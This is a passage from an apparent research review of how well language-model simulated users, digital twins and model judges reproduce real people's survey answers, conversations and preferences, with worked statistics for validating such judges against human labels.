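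The models sometimes produced large differences between groups that barely differ in reality. On an international question about whether the government or individuals should take more responsibility for providing for people, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points, while the simulated ones differed by 74. In 28% of the international comparisons, Sonnet 4.6 produced a gap of at least 25 points between groups that really differ by 10 or less, and other models did so in up to 41%. A company using Sonnet 4.6's answers to find the group with the strongest opinion would have picked the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones.

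Part of this exaggeration would appear even if a judge knew the groups perfectly. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group agree with a statement. Group membership then explains 4% of the variation in their answers. To be right as often as possible, the judge has to predict agreement for everyone in the first group and disagreement for everyone in the second, so group membership explains 100% of the variation in its predictions. The lookup table has the same problem, and calculating η² for its predictions would show how much of the models' exaggeration comes from guessing the most likely answer.

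Asking for probabilities should reduce this effect if the calculation uses all of them, but group differences were still too large with that prompt. Using a more capable model did not solve the problem. On the American questions, Sonnet 4.6's median η² was 0.10 above the human value, compared with 0.06 above for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that models match a demographic profile to a stereotypical answer. They tested only demographic prompts and do not claim that richer profiles would fail in the same way.

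### Unequal accuracy across groups

Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a statistical method that combines decision trees, to predict a twin's accuracy from the person's demographics. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues suggest that the language model's training data represents some of these groups better, but they did not test this. People with moderate views may also choose answers near the middle of the scale more often, where a cautious prediction is likely to fall.

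Groups also differ in how consistently their members answer. Park and colleagues measured the gap in Opus 5.5's accuracy between the groups it predicted best and worst. They compared it with the gap between those groups in how closely people's answers matched their own two weeks later.

| Groups compared by | Gap with demographic facts | Gap with interview and survey | Gap in people's own consistency |
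|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 points | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Income | 3.7 points | 2.6 points | 3.9 points |
| Political ideology | 7.9 points | 5.2 points | 5.2 points |

With rich profiles, none of these gaps was larger than the gap in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

Jia and colleagues found no large differences in accuracy by gender, age or household stage. Peng and colleagues found their clearest differences by education, income, politics and religion, so the two findings are compatible.

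### Opinions that lean one way

Averaging over many people partly cancels out random errors but leaves any consistent slant. Peng and colleagues looked for a slant by comparing the twins' average opinions with the participants'. The twins were more likely to think that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They also objected less to hiring algorithms and saw targeted advertising as less of a threat to privacy. Peng and colleagues call these opinions "pro-human" and "pro-technology". They suggest that the slant could come from the training text, training on human feedback, or developers' general instructions to the model.

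They noticed these patterns after seeing the results, and "pro-human" is a loose category. It also includes the twins' stronger belief that people should take care of themselves, which fits awkwardly with higher taxes for healthcare. The individual differences are better evidence than the label. (Language models that play users in conversations have a related fault, which is that they are often too cooperative.)

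Park and colleagues checked for political slant on 92 questions related to ideology. Opus 5.5's answers leaned liberal by 0.03 standard deviations when it was given demographic facts, and conservative by 0.01 when it was given interviews and survey answers. Both amounts are negligible, though the test measured only left-right slant, not trust in technology.

If a model's predictions are consistently too high or too low, an evaluator who has some real answers can correct them by shifting the predictions for each question. Zhang and Ma (2026) tried this with personality questions in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. The correction largely removed the difference in average scores between people and their digital twins, but it had little effect on the between-person correlations, because moving everyone's prediction by the same amount doesn't help identify who would give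 the higher answer.

### Too much knowledge and too much rationality

Twins were also more accurate than their human counterparts on factual questions about fees in shops and how recommendation algorithms work, and they chose the textbook answer more often on questions about using numbers in decisions. This happened even though the prompt told GPT-4.1 to allow for human limitations and the profile included the person's answers to 85 questions testing cognitive ability. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model's broad knowledge.

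Zhang and Ma found the same problem in newer models. In a classic experiment on anchoring, people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many African countries there are, and their estimates move towards that number. Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases, whatever number came first. When people are asked whether they would take a vaccine that carries a risk of its own, about 45% typically refuse. Across the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a rate, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused.

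Richer profiles did not fix this problem in the economic games either. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on other participants' choices, it contributed too much instead.

This error matters even when the proxy judge only chooses between two replies. The user who likes thorough answers and doesn't know that silver tarnishes would choose the long answer about the necklace despite its mistake, but a twin that cannot exclude the model's information about silver would choose the short one for her.

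### Famous experiments and new ones

Several of the 19 studies repeated published experiments, some with new materials. The twins sometimes reproduced a published result when the real participants did not.

| Effect | Materials | Real people | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people are organ donors when that is the default | Original wording of a 2003 study | No significant effect | Strong effect |
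| More people choose green energy when that is the default | Published scenario with new company names | Strong effect | No significant effect |
| A product becomes more popular beside a clearly inferior one (attraction effect) | New product descriptions | Effect | No significant effect |
| A product becomes more popular as the middle option of three (compromise effect) | New product descriptions | No significant effect | Opposite effect |
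| Thinking about accuracy makes people favour true headlines when sharing | Published method with new entertainment headlines | No significant effect | Strong effect |

The contrast was sharpest for organ donation, where 88% of the twins stayed donors when that was the default, compared with 61% of the people. Peng and colleagues think the experiment's published result was probably in GPT-4.1's training data. The headline study fits this explanation too. The original research used political news, where reminders about accuracy helped. GPT-4.1 showed the same effect with entertaining stories, but the real participants did not.

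Memorised findings are a plausible explanation, but these comparisons don't prove it. The energy scenario, described as novel in the paper's main text, was a published scenario with the company names changed, according to the supplement. Organ donation and electricity also differ in many other ways. The missing attraction effect could equally come from the model choosing more rationally than people do, since a clearly inferior third product shouldn't affect a choice between the other two.

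Other famous experiments complicate the explanation further. Zhang and Ma tested six models on 16 well-known effects that had appeared in the Twin-2K-500 participants' own answers. Gemma-4-31B reproduced only five and DeepSeek V4-Flash eleven. On a question about the number of countries that tested anchoring, one of the best-known findings in psychology, the models gave the correct number instead of showing the bias. A stricter test would keep the structure of a famous experiment but change the story enough that a model was unlikely to recognise it, then give both versions to the same people and their twins.

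One of the five published experiments that Park and colleagues repeated measured people's willingness to harm others who had been described in dehumanising terms. Real participants showed almost no effect (d = 0.04). Opus 5.5 produced a significant effect (0.23) when given demographic facts, and a significant effect in the opposite direction (−0.16) when given survey answers. When given interviews, with or without survey answers, it produced no significant effect, as in the human sample. Recall of the original study might explain the effect from demographic facts, but it can't explain the reversed effect from survey answers.

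Experts also find it hard to foresee these errors. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly academics, students and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments. The real effect among people was within the margin of error of the experts' average prediction in all five, but the effect among twins was outside it in three.

### Why the interview study looks better

Park and colleagues report much more favourable results from interviews with 1,052 people, partly because the two teams scored predictions differently. Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so random answers scored 0.629, whereas random guesses matched 35% of the answers in the interview study. This left Peng and colleagues less room for improvement, but it cannot explain why they found a gain of 0.2 points when the interview study found one of nine.

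The choice of correlation matters more, and Zhang and Ma compared two kinds on the same set of predictions. Correlations across each person's questions were medium to large, but correlations between people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers. The same twins can therefore seem accurate or inaccurate depending on which correlation a study reports. The high personality correlations in the interview study are across each person's traits, so they can't be compared with the 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found between people.

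Using a better model does not seem to close much of the gap. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the panel's earlier answers. None was significantly better than the ordinary GPT-4.1. Their best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 set to answer with as little randomness as possible. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on 10 million choices from psychology experiments, did worse. Opus 5.5 is newer than any model in the 19-study test and might do better, but neither paper tests this.

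Both teams also varied their prompts. Peng and colleagues cut the profile to about a tenth of its length and got very similar results. Park and colleagues tried several prompt variants on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy. Neither team reports trying the other's prompt on its own participants. Small changes to a prompt can still alter the prediction for one person. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options on the American questions, about 10% of the Claude models' predictions changed, compared with 1% to 3% when they ran the same prompt twice.

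The best-supported explanation is that the questions in the interview study were closer to what its profiles contained. Its transcripts covered work, family, religion and politics, as did much of the survey. The Twin-2K-500 profiles covered personality, reasoning and economic preferences, while the questions in the new studies were about topics such as digital certificates for luxury goods.

To find out whether the problem lay in the profiles or the model, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost on the same profiles, along with other participants' answers to each new question. The 2024 survey test by Dong and colleagues lacked this check. Even when XGBoost was trained on 650 people's answers, its between-person correlation stayed below 0.29. GPT-4.1 did as well as XGBoost trained on about 180 people. The profiles evidently contained little information about the new questions, although GPT-4.1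 did not use all of it. A similar method predicted nearly three-quarters of the survey answers in the interview study, where the answers were easier to predict from what the researchers knew about each person.

Zhang and Ma tested relevance more directly by predicting personality answers from different parts of the same profiles. The parts most relevant to personality worked nearly as well as the whole profile, while demographic facts alone worked less well. Jia and colleagues found a smaller effect when they used the Dutch panel's one-off surveys to predict answers to its regular questionnaires. With no personal information, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers. Adding background facts raised this to 50.7%, adding a summary of earlier answers raised it to 52.1%, and adding the earlier answers closest in meaning to each question raised it to 53.1%.

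The negative results from Chen and colleagues, who gave their models only demographic facts, fit this explanation. In the interview study, Opus 5.5 scored barely a point higher with such facts than it would have by always guessing the most common answer.

An experiment still to be done is to interview members of the Twin-2K-500 panel and have their twins answer the 19 studies again using the interviews. If the correlation rose well above 0.20, the original profiles were too narrow. Otherwise, a person's life story may be of little use for predicting what they think of a luxury handbag's digital certificate or which of two necklace answers they prefer.

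## Simulated users who hold a conversation and rate it

Unlike a digital twin answering a fixed survey, a simulated user affects how the conversation goes. If it is clearer or more patient than a real customer, the AI system it talks to has an easier task. Even if it then rates the conversation exactly as the customer would, the customer's own conversation would have gone differently.

### A customer-service test, step by step

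*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems. It has 115 tasks from an online shop and 50 from an airline. In one task, OpenAI's GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop can do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. GPT-4's instructions add that she is in debt, sad and "very brief".

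The system being tested is an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools to look up and change orders. It is given the shop's rules but not the customer's instructions, so it has to find out what she wants by talking to her. GPT-4 isn't shown what the agent does in the shop's database. The conversation ends when GPT-4 writes a stop marker.

A program then checks the result. The agent passes only if it has returned the water bottle, changed nothing else in the database, and told the customer both amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. This check works only if the instructions allow a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to look for ambiguities. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the customer was satisfied. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass even if it processed the return without her confirmation.

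*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added a satisfaction survey. After each conversation, the customer gives an overall score from 1 to 5 and reports whether the agent completed the task, how efficient and human-like it was, how smoothly the conversation went, and whether they would use the agent again.

A simulated user that also completes the survey has to judge like a person as well as behave like one. Researchers can test its behaviour by comparing its messages with people's and checking whether the agent succeeds as often with simulated users as with people. They can test its judgment separately by having it rate conversations that people have already had and rated.

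### Customers who are too easy to serve

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task, producing 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent.

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, a participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, simulating the customer, replied, "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273." The participant took eight turns to finish and GPT-4o took three. Overall, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. People more often accused the agent of something, while simulated users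 more often proposed another approach.

Zhou and colleagues combine such comparisons in a User-Sim Index, the plain average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four scores cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer handles uncertainty and clarification, and reactions to errors. For each behaviour, if M is the simulated rate and H is the human rate,

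similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o therefore gets 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) = 48 for politeness, but only 7 for short messages. The fifth score starts at 100 and falls as the difference grows between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, within groups of tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth score is based in the same way on the difference between the model's survey ratings and people's.

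The human groups scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 and Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, both below the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B at 69.5. The behaviour scores compare averages across all customers, so a model could match people's average politeness and still make the retired driver far too polite. The participants were also acting, since none of them had an air purifier to return.

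GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It completed more with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, up to 77.8%, and fewer with four models that developers had specially trained to imitate users or characters. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, treats lower success with specially trained user models as a sign of realism, because cooperative simulations had hidden the assistants' weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues disagree about the four models in their own test, which they think were just bad at following the role instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. Only a comparison with people can show whether a low success rate comes from a simulated customer's realism or its confusion.

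Telling a model to act more like a person can make one behaviour more human but another less so. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But its share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

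### Satisfied customers and completed tasks

Zhou and colleagues describe simulated feedback as uniformly more positive than people's, but in their detailed results, GPT-5.1 rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points. Its other ratings were higher than people's, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again.

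The database check can't replace a customer's rating. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of these people may have been wrong, since a customer can't see the database and may be satisfied with the wrong refund. In other cases, the check may have rejected a solution that suited the customer.

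Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, found that satisfaction revealed nothing about success on τ²-bench, the benchmark's successor. Three people read 150 conversations between agents and simulated customers and rated how satisfying they were. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the task, practically the same as the 57.3% failure rate in the whole sample. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 predicted these ratings well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. A company could therefore validate its model judge against human ratings and still not know whether customers were getting their refunds. (The readers' ratings are third-party labels.)

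A judge with more information did better. Bodhwani and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the customer's goal and a record of the agent's actions, and told it to consider whether the agent had solved the problem. Only 20% of the conversations it accepted had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations. Its ranking of 25 agents closely matched their true success rates (correlation 0.94). But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. A company choosing between two versions of an already good assistant will usually face such close comparisons.

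Training may improve the ratings themselves. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tests trained simulated users that rate the assistant after each reply. The test used 909 tutoring and writing conversations collected by Dou and colleagues, with the real users' own ratings as first-person labels. At every model size tested, the trained simulated users' average ratings followed the real users' ratings more closely than ordinary prompted models' ratings did.

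### When simulated customers make hard tasks look harder

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested the same benchmark with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and reached a seemingly different conclusion. They first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. Each participant played the customer in four of these tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

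With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with simulated customers. The simulated customers made the hardest tasks look too hard and the moderate ones too easy, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that most models made the agent look too good.

The simulation also overestimated the agent's overall success rate. Across the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% of the time with Americans. The simulation underestimated the agent's success rate at the hardest level by 30.8 percentage points, but overestimated it at the other five levels by about 12 points on average, which more than offset the underestimate.

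Seshadri and colleagues' choice of tasks also explains some of the gap on the hardest ones. An agent that completes a task one time in five on average has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, which would put the task in the 0% group. Running that task again would probably give a better result even with the same simulated customer. The agent also couldn't score below 0% with people, so any difference in that group had to show it doing better with people. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by basing each task's difficulty on the average across all their simulated users. The studies also used different agents and tasks, so their numbers shouldn't match exactly.

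Seshadri and colleagues measured the typical gap between simulated and human success rates across the six difficulty levels, and compared several groups of people aged 18 to 34. People in the American groups described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated success |
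|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated customers matched speakers of African American and Indian English worst. The Indian participants' overall success rate was only about four points below the simulated 50%, because errors at different difficulty levels partly cancelled out. Each group had roughly 27 conversations per difficulty level, so chance alone would produce gaps of several points and may explain the difference between Kenya and Nigeria.

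Among Americans of all ages, the agent succeeded at 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American English. The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers could miss how much worse it serves speakers of African American English. Describing the customer's background in the prompt does not reliably help. Adding a typical local name and a city reduced the gap for Indian participants by 7.9 points but increased it for Kenyans by 8.6.

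The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones. They blamed the customer in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. They blamed the agent alone in 24.5% of the human conversations and 48.9% of the simulated ones. Human customers misunderstood things or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only simulated failures would see too few failures of this kind.

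### Predicting when people will trust an answer

Rel-A.I., an experiment that Kaitlyn Zhou and others published in 2025, is a simpler test, with one decision and no conversation. In it, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the complete answer or look it up themselves. There were 15 reliance rates, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of certainty in the wording. People relied on the answer 83% to 90% of the time when the AI sounded certain, and 6% to 15% when it sounded unsure.

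In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (October 2026), Wang and Hu repeated the experiment with language models in place of people. They tested open-weight models with up to 72 billion parameters, but no leading commercial model. In the more controlled of their two tests, Mistral Small came closest to people's reliance rates, but was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. For college mathematics questions with confident wording, for example, it relied on the answer 43% of the time, while people did so 90% of the time.

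Mistral Small also misjudged how much reliance differs between subjects, by an average of 8.3 points. Assuming no difference between subjects gives a smaller error of 4.6 points. The tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B had the same 4.6-point error because it chose to look up every answer, and so showed no difference between subjects. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points, but they had to assume all decisions were independent because the original study released only averages.

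Several models ranked the 15 conditions well, with correlations of up to 0.88, mostly because they relied more on confident answers. Such rankings can help a designer learn whether confident wording increases trust, but not how many people will trust a particular answer. As in the customer-service test, changing the prompt had mixed effects. When Wang and Hu added varied descriptions of users, the error in Phi-3.5-mini's reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error on differences between subjects rose from 10.3 to 17.2.

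### Better results with simulated interviewees

Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *InterviewPlayground*, report much better results for simulated people in research interviews. They compared five AI interviewers, which ask open-ended questions and follow up on the answers. Each interviewer talked to 30 people about each of three topics: weight management, Asian American identity and politics, and the use of AI at work. This made 15 studies with 450 people in total. Each interviewer then talked to 30 simulated participants per topic.

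The simulated participants were more elaborate than a model that only follows a role description. Each had a short biography, 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high level of each of six traits, such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose personal matters. For each question, a program retrieved the five most relevant memories, with some random error to imitate forgetting, and a language model used them to write an answer.

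Ivey and colleagues compared the 15 human studies with their simulated counterparts on 12 measures and found an average correlation of 0.86. The correlation was 0.95 for how much of the interview plan the answers covered and practically 1 for how often the interviewer offered support or encouragement. That last measure depends mostly on the interviewer, which was the same system in both settings. The correlations are for averages over 30 people, not for individuals. The researchers also set the mix of traits using data from the same 450 people, and someone trying to avoid recruiting people wouldn't have that data.

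The two measures of how participants felt were the least accurate, with correlations of 0.67 for overall experience and 0.60 for comfort. Real participants filled in a survey, while Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the simulated participants' ratings from the transcripts. These estimates were too low, whereas GPT-5.1 rated the customer-service agent too highly. The correlation for comfort ranged from 0.37 to 0.96, depending on which model played the participants.

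The transcripts offer a partial explanation. When a sensitive question made simulated participants uncomfortable, they tended to object openly, for example with "I don't really want to get into it." Real people often kept quiet and mentioned their discomfort in the survey afterwards. Objecting also encourages the interviewer to change the subject, so people who kept quiet may have faced more of the questions they disliked. Experts rated excerpts from simulated participants as just as realistic as those from people, despite this difference in when they complained.

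### Counsellors who write the patient's rules

Language models also play patients, a role that medical schools have long given to trained actors. Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Roleplay-doh*, developed a tool that lets experienced counsellors create simulated patients for beginners to practise on. The counsellor describes a difficult case from memory, and GPT-4 plays the patient in a text conversation. The counsellor can praise, criticise or rewrite any of the patient's replies, and a language model turns the comment into a general rule, such as responding to encouraging words with hesitation.

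In early tests, about 20% of GPT-4's replies broke a rule or didn't fit the conversation. A reply might sound hesitant, for instance, when nobody had said anything encouraging. Louie and colleagues therefore added a check that splits each rule into yes-or-no questions, identifies which ones apply, and rewrites the reply if it fails any of them. In a test on 40 exchanges where errors had occurred, counsellors thought the checked version followed the rules better in 35% of cases and worse in 5%, and they rated the rest as ties.

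In the main study, 25 counsellors wrote 123 rules for simulated patients. Many wanted the patients to be brief and wary of seeking help, but some rules contradicted each other. Twelve patients were supposed to ask for advice, and three were supposed to avoid looking for solutions. Real patients include both kinds, so a single set of rules would misrepresent many of them.

Each counsellor talked to a version of the patient based only on the written case, then to one that also followed the rules. Five of the counsellors later read transcripts of all 25 pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. Everyone gave ratings from 1 to 7.

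| Rating | Increase according to creators | Increase according to outside raters |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Resembles the past case (creators) or a typical case (outside raters) | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Ready to use as a training partner | 0.64 | 0.39 |

The creators knew which version followed their rules, which may have made them rate it more generously. They also always met that version second and spent longer with it. But the two groups also had different standards, since a creator could compare the patient with a particular person, while the outside raters had only their general experience of patients.

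The outside raters also disagreed with each other about which version was better (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.05 and 0.23). They often noticed the same behaviour but valued it differently. For one patient, two raters agreed that the version without rules solved its problems too quickly. One of them still preferred it, because they found the version with rules formulaic and robotic. The patient's creator thought the version with rules talked like an actual person.

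The creator's higher ratings show only that the simulation moved closer to what the creator remembered, because the person behind the case never saw the result. The creator may still have been right about that patient, since only the creator had met the person.

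## Checking a model judge against real people before relying on it

Most companies can reach at least some of their users, unlike the counsellors who worked from memories of past patients. They can use a few hundred answers from those users to check whether a model judge is accurate enough to use in place of asking the rest.

### State the decision

The company behind the retired driver's chatbot might use a model judge to choose which necklace answer to show him, to estimate what share of its users like short answers, or to pick which of two assistants to launch. A judge too unreliable to choose for the driver may still be good enough to pick the better assistant.

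The evaluator should also choose a model, a prompt and a profile format before the final test. Cummins (2025) compared 252 configurations for simulating survey respondents and found that the configurations varied substantially in how well they ranked participants. Trying many set-ups on the same data and reporting the best one's score overstates its accuracy. If 20 set-ups each had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent errors, the best would score about 75% on 300 comparisons by luck. The final test should therefore use answers that played no part in choosing the set-up.

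### Collect first-person labels, some of them twice

The labels have to come from the people whose preferences the judge will predict. The evaluator should pick those people at random, because volunteers who enjoy surveys may also enjoy long answers. Each person should see the real replies and be able to say that neither is better.

With 300 comparisons and 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is

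1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 300) = 0.052

so the judge's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 75%. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent. If 30 people supply ten each, and the judge understands some of them better than others, the 300 comparisons carry less information. With a correlation of 0.1 between the judge's successes on the same person, they are worth about 158 independent ones, and the margin grows to seven points.

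A judge that is right about 70% of the time across users may be more or less accurate for the driver. Measuring its accuracy for him requires comparing its judgments with his own answers, and 20 answers would leave a margin of error of 20 percentage points either way.

Asking people some of the questions again a couple of weeks later shows how often they agree with their earlier answers. This test-retest agreement can be used to estimate the highest score a judge could reach. With 60 repeated questions and 80% agreement, the margin of error is ten points, so the estimate is rough. The repeats also identify pairs on which people keep changing their minds, where a wrong prediction matters less.

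### Run the generic baseline and the shuffled profile

The evaluator then scores the judge, a generic baseline, and the judge given someone else's profile on the same comparisons. Because the comparisons are shared, the margin of error for the difference between any two scores depends on how often one is right and the other is wrong.

Suppose the judge gets 210 of the 300 comparisons right and the baseline gets 195. Both are right on 165, only the judge is right on 45, and only the baseline is right on 30. The judge leads by five points, with a margin of error of 5.6 points, so the profile may have added nothing. If the two kept differing this often, the evaluator would need nearly 800 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point lead. With only 300, the evaluator should expect to detect a profile's benefit only if it is large.

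### Break the errors down by group

An average error of zero can hide large errors in opposite directions. For example, a judge's estimate of the share of users who like short answers might be eight points too high for older users and eight points too low for younger users. If the groups are equally large, its estimate for all users combined is right, but its estimate of the gap between the groups is off by 16 points.

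Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, warn that high accuracy gives little protection against biased results. They cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When researchers used its labels in place of people's in a regression, which estimates how one thing varies with another, the result was off by roughly 30%. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so about 40% of the time.

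Breaking results down by group leaves few comparisons in each group. If 300 comparisons cover six groups of 50, each group's accuracy has a margin of error of about 13 points. An evaluator who cares about a small group, such as users who write in a second language, has to recruit extra people from it and then give them less weight in the overall average.

### Break the errors down by system

Choosing between recommender systems can be easier for a language model than predicting an individual's preferences. Otero and Parapar tested both tasks on one set of film ratings in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (July 2026). They sampled 500 MovieLens users and gave Llama 4 Scout 80% of each person's ratings, either directly, as a profile the model had written from them, or both ways. The model then predicted that person's remaining ratings.

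They also scored 31 recommender runs (different algorithms, some with several settings), first with people's real ratings and then with the model's. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of runs is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed. They did this for two standard measures, average precision and NDCG, which both reward putting good films near the top of a recommendation list.

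| What the model saw | Average error in a rating (scale 0 to 5) | τ, average precision | τ, NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written profile | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Past ratings | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

A judge whose scores were off by more than a point on average still put nearly all pairs of systems in the right order. The set-up with the smallest individual errors didn't produce the best ranking.

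Part of this agreement probably has little to do with the model's judgment. Both rankings counted films a user hadn't rated as irrelevant, so systems scored higher in both for recommending films the user had rated at all. A judge that gave every rated film four stars might also have ranked the systems well, but Otero and Parapar don't report such a baseline.

When the model filled in missing ratings for films the systems had recommended, τ fell to between 0.77 and 0.82, so about one pair of systems in ten changed places. Nobody had rated those films, so the data can't show which order was right. Systems that recommend popular films tend to score well, and the extra ratings usually weakened that tendency. But on Goodbooks, a collection limited to 10,000 popular books, they strengthened it, as measured by NDCG.

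### A correct ranking and a reversed one

A model judge can be wrong about many individual users and still rank two assistants correctly. Suppose 1,000 users each compare replies from two assistants, North and South, and 600 prefer North. If the judge is right about 70% of the users in each group, it picks North for 420 of the 600 who prefer North and for 120 of the 400 who prefer South. North wins by 540 verdicts to 460, although the judge is wrong about 300 users. Its errors shrink North's lead from 20 percentage points to eight.

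Now suppose South opens its replies with phrases such as "As a retired bus driver, you may prefer". The users don't care, and 600 still prefer North. But the judge favours replies that explicitly mention the user's traits, as several open-weight models did in the WildChat study. It now correctly identifies nearly all the users who prefer South but misses many of those who prefer North.

| | Judge with even errors | Judge that rewards mentions |
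|---|---|---|
| Correct about the 600 who prefer North | 420 | 330 |
| Correct about the 400 who prefer South | 280 | 370 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Verdicts for North | 540 | 360 |
| Verdicts for South | 460 | 640 |

The accuracy is the same, but the ranking is reversed. An evaluator who reports only the 70% would miss the reversal, but would see it by calculating accuracy separately for North's supporters (55%) and South's (92.5%).

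Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct the judge's bias towards mentions. Going from 1,000 verdicts to a million narrows the margin of error on North's estimated share from three points to a tenth of a point, but the estimate stays at 36%. Averaging reduces errors that fall in both directions, whereas this bias favours South every time South uses such a phrase. To find out how much the bias distorts the verdicts, the company has to compare them with users' own answers.

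### Correct the estimate

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a large number of model verdicts with a smaller number of human answers. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed a version with an adjustable weight. For an average or a share, the estimate is

estimate = ȳₙ + λ × (f̄_N − f̄ₙ)

Here ȳₙ is the average answer of the n people the company asked, f̄ₙ is the judge's average verdict for the same people, and f̄_N is its average verdict for N other people the company didn't ask. The weight λ sets how much the verdicts count. At λ = 0, the formula uses only people's answers. At λ = 1, it takes the judge's average verdict for the N others and corrects it by the judge's average error on the n people asked.

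The correction works because the judge's lean appears in both f̄_N and f̄ₙ. If the company chose the n people at random, the judge should favour South equally in both groups, and the subtraction removes the lean. The bracket is then zero on average, so the estimate centres on people's real preferences whatever fixed weight the company picks.

Suppose the company asks 200 random users, and 61% prefer North. The judge that rewards mentions picks North for 38% of those 200 and for 36% of 10,000 others. This small difference suggests that the 200 happen to include slightly too many people who like North. With λ = 0.485, the estimate is

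0.61 + 0.485 × (0.36 − 0.38) = 0.60

and North is ahead again, despite a judge that on its own would have chosen South.

The weight comes from the variance, which measures how much the estimate would change from one sample to another:

variance = λ² × var(f)/N + var(y − λf)/n

The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's average, which more verdicts reduce. The second comes from the limited number of human answers. If r is the correlation between people's answers and the judge's verdicts about them, the best weight and the variance it gives are

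λ = r × sd(y) / [sd(f) × (1 + n/N)]

variance = var(y)/n × [1 − r²/(1 + n/N)]

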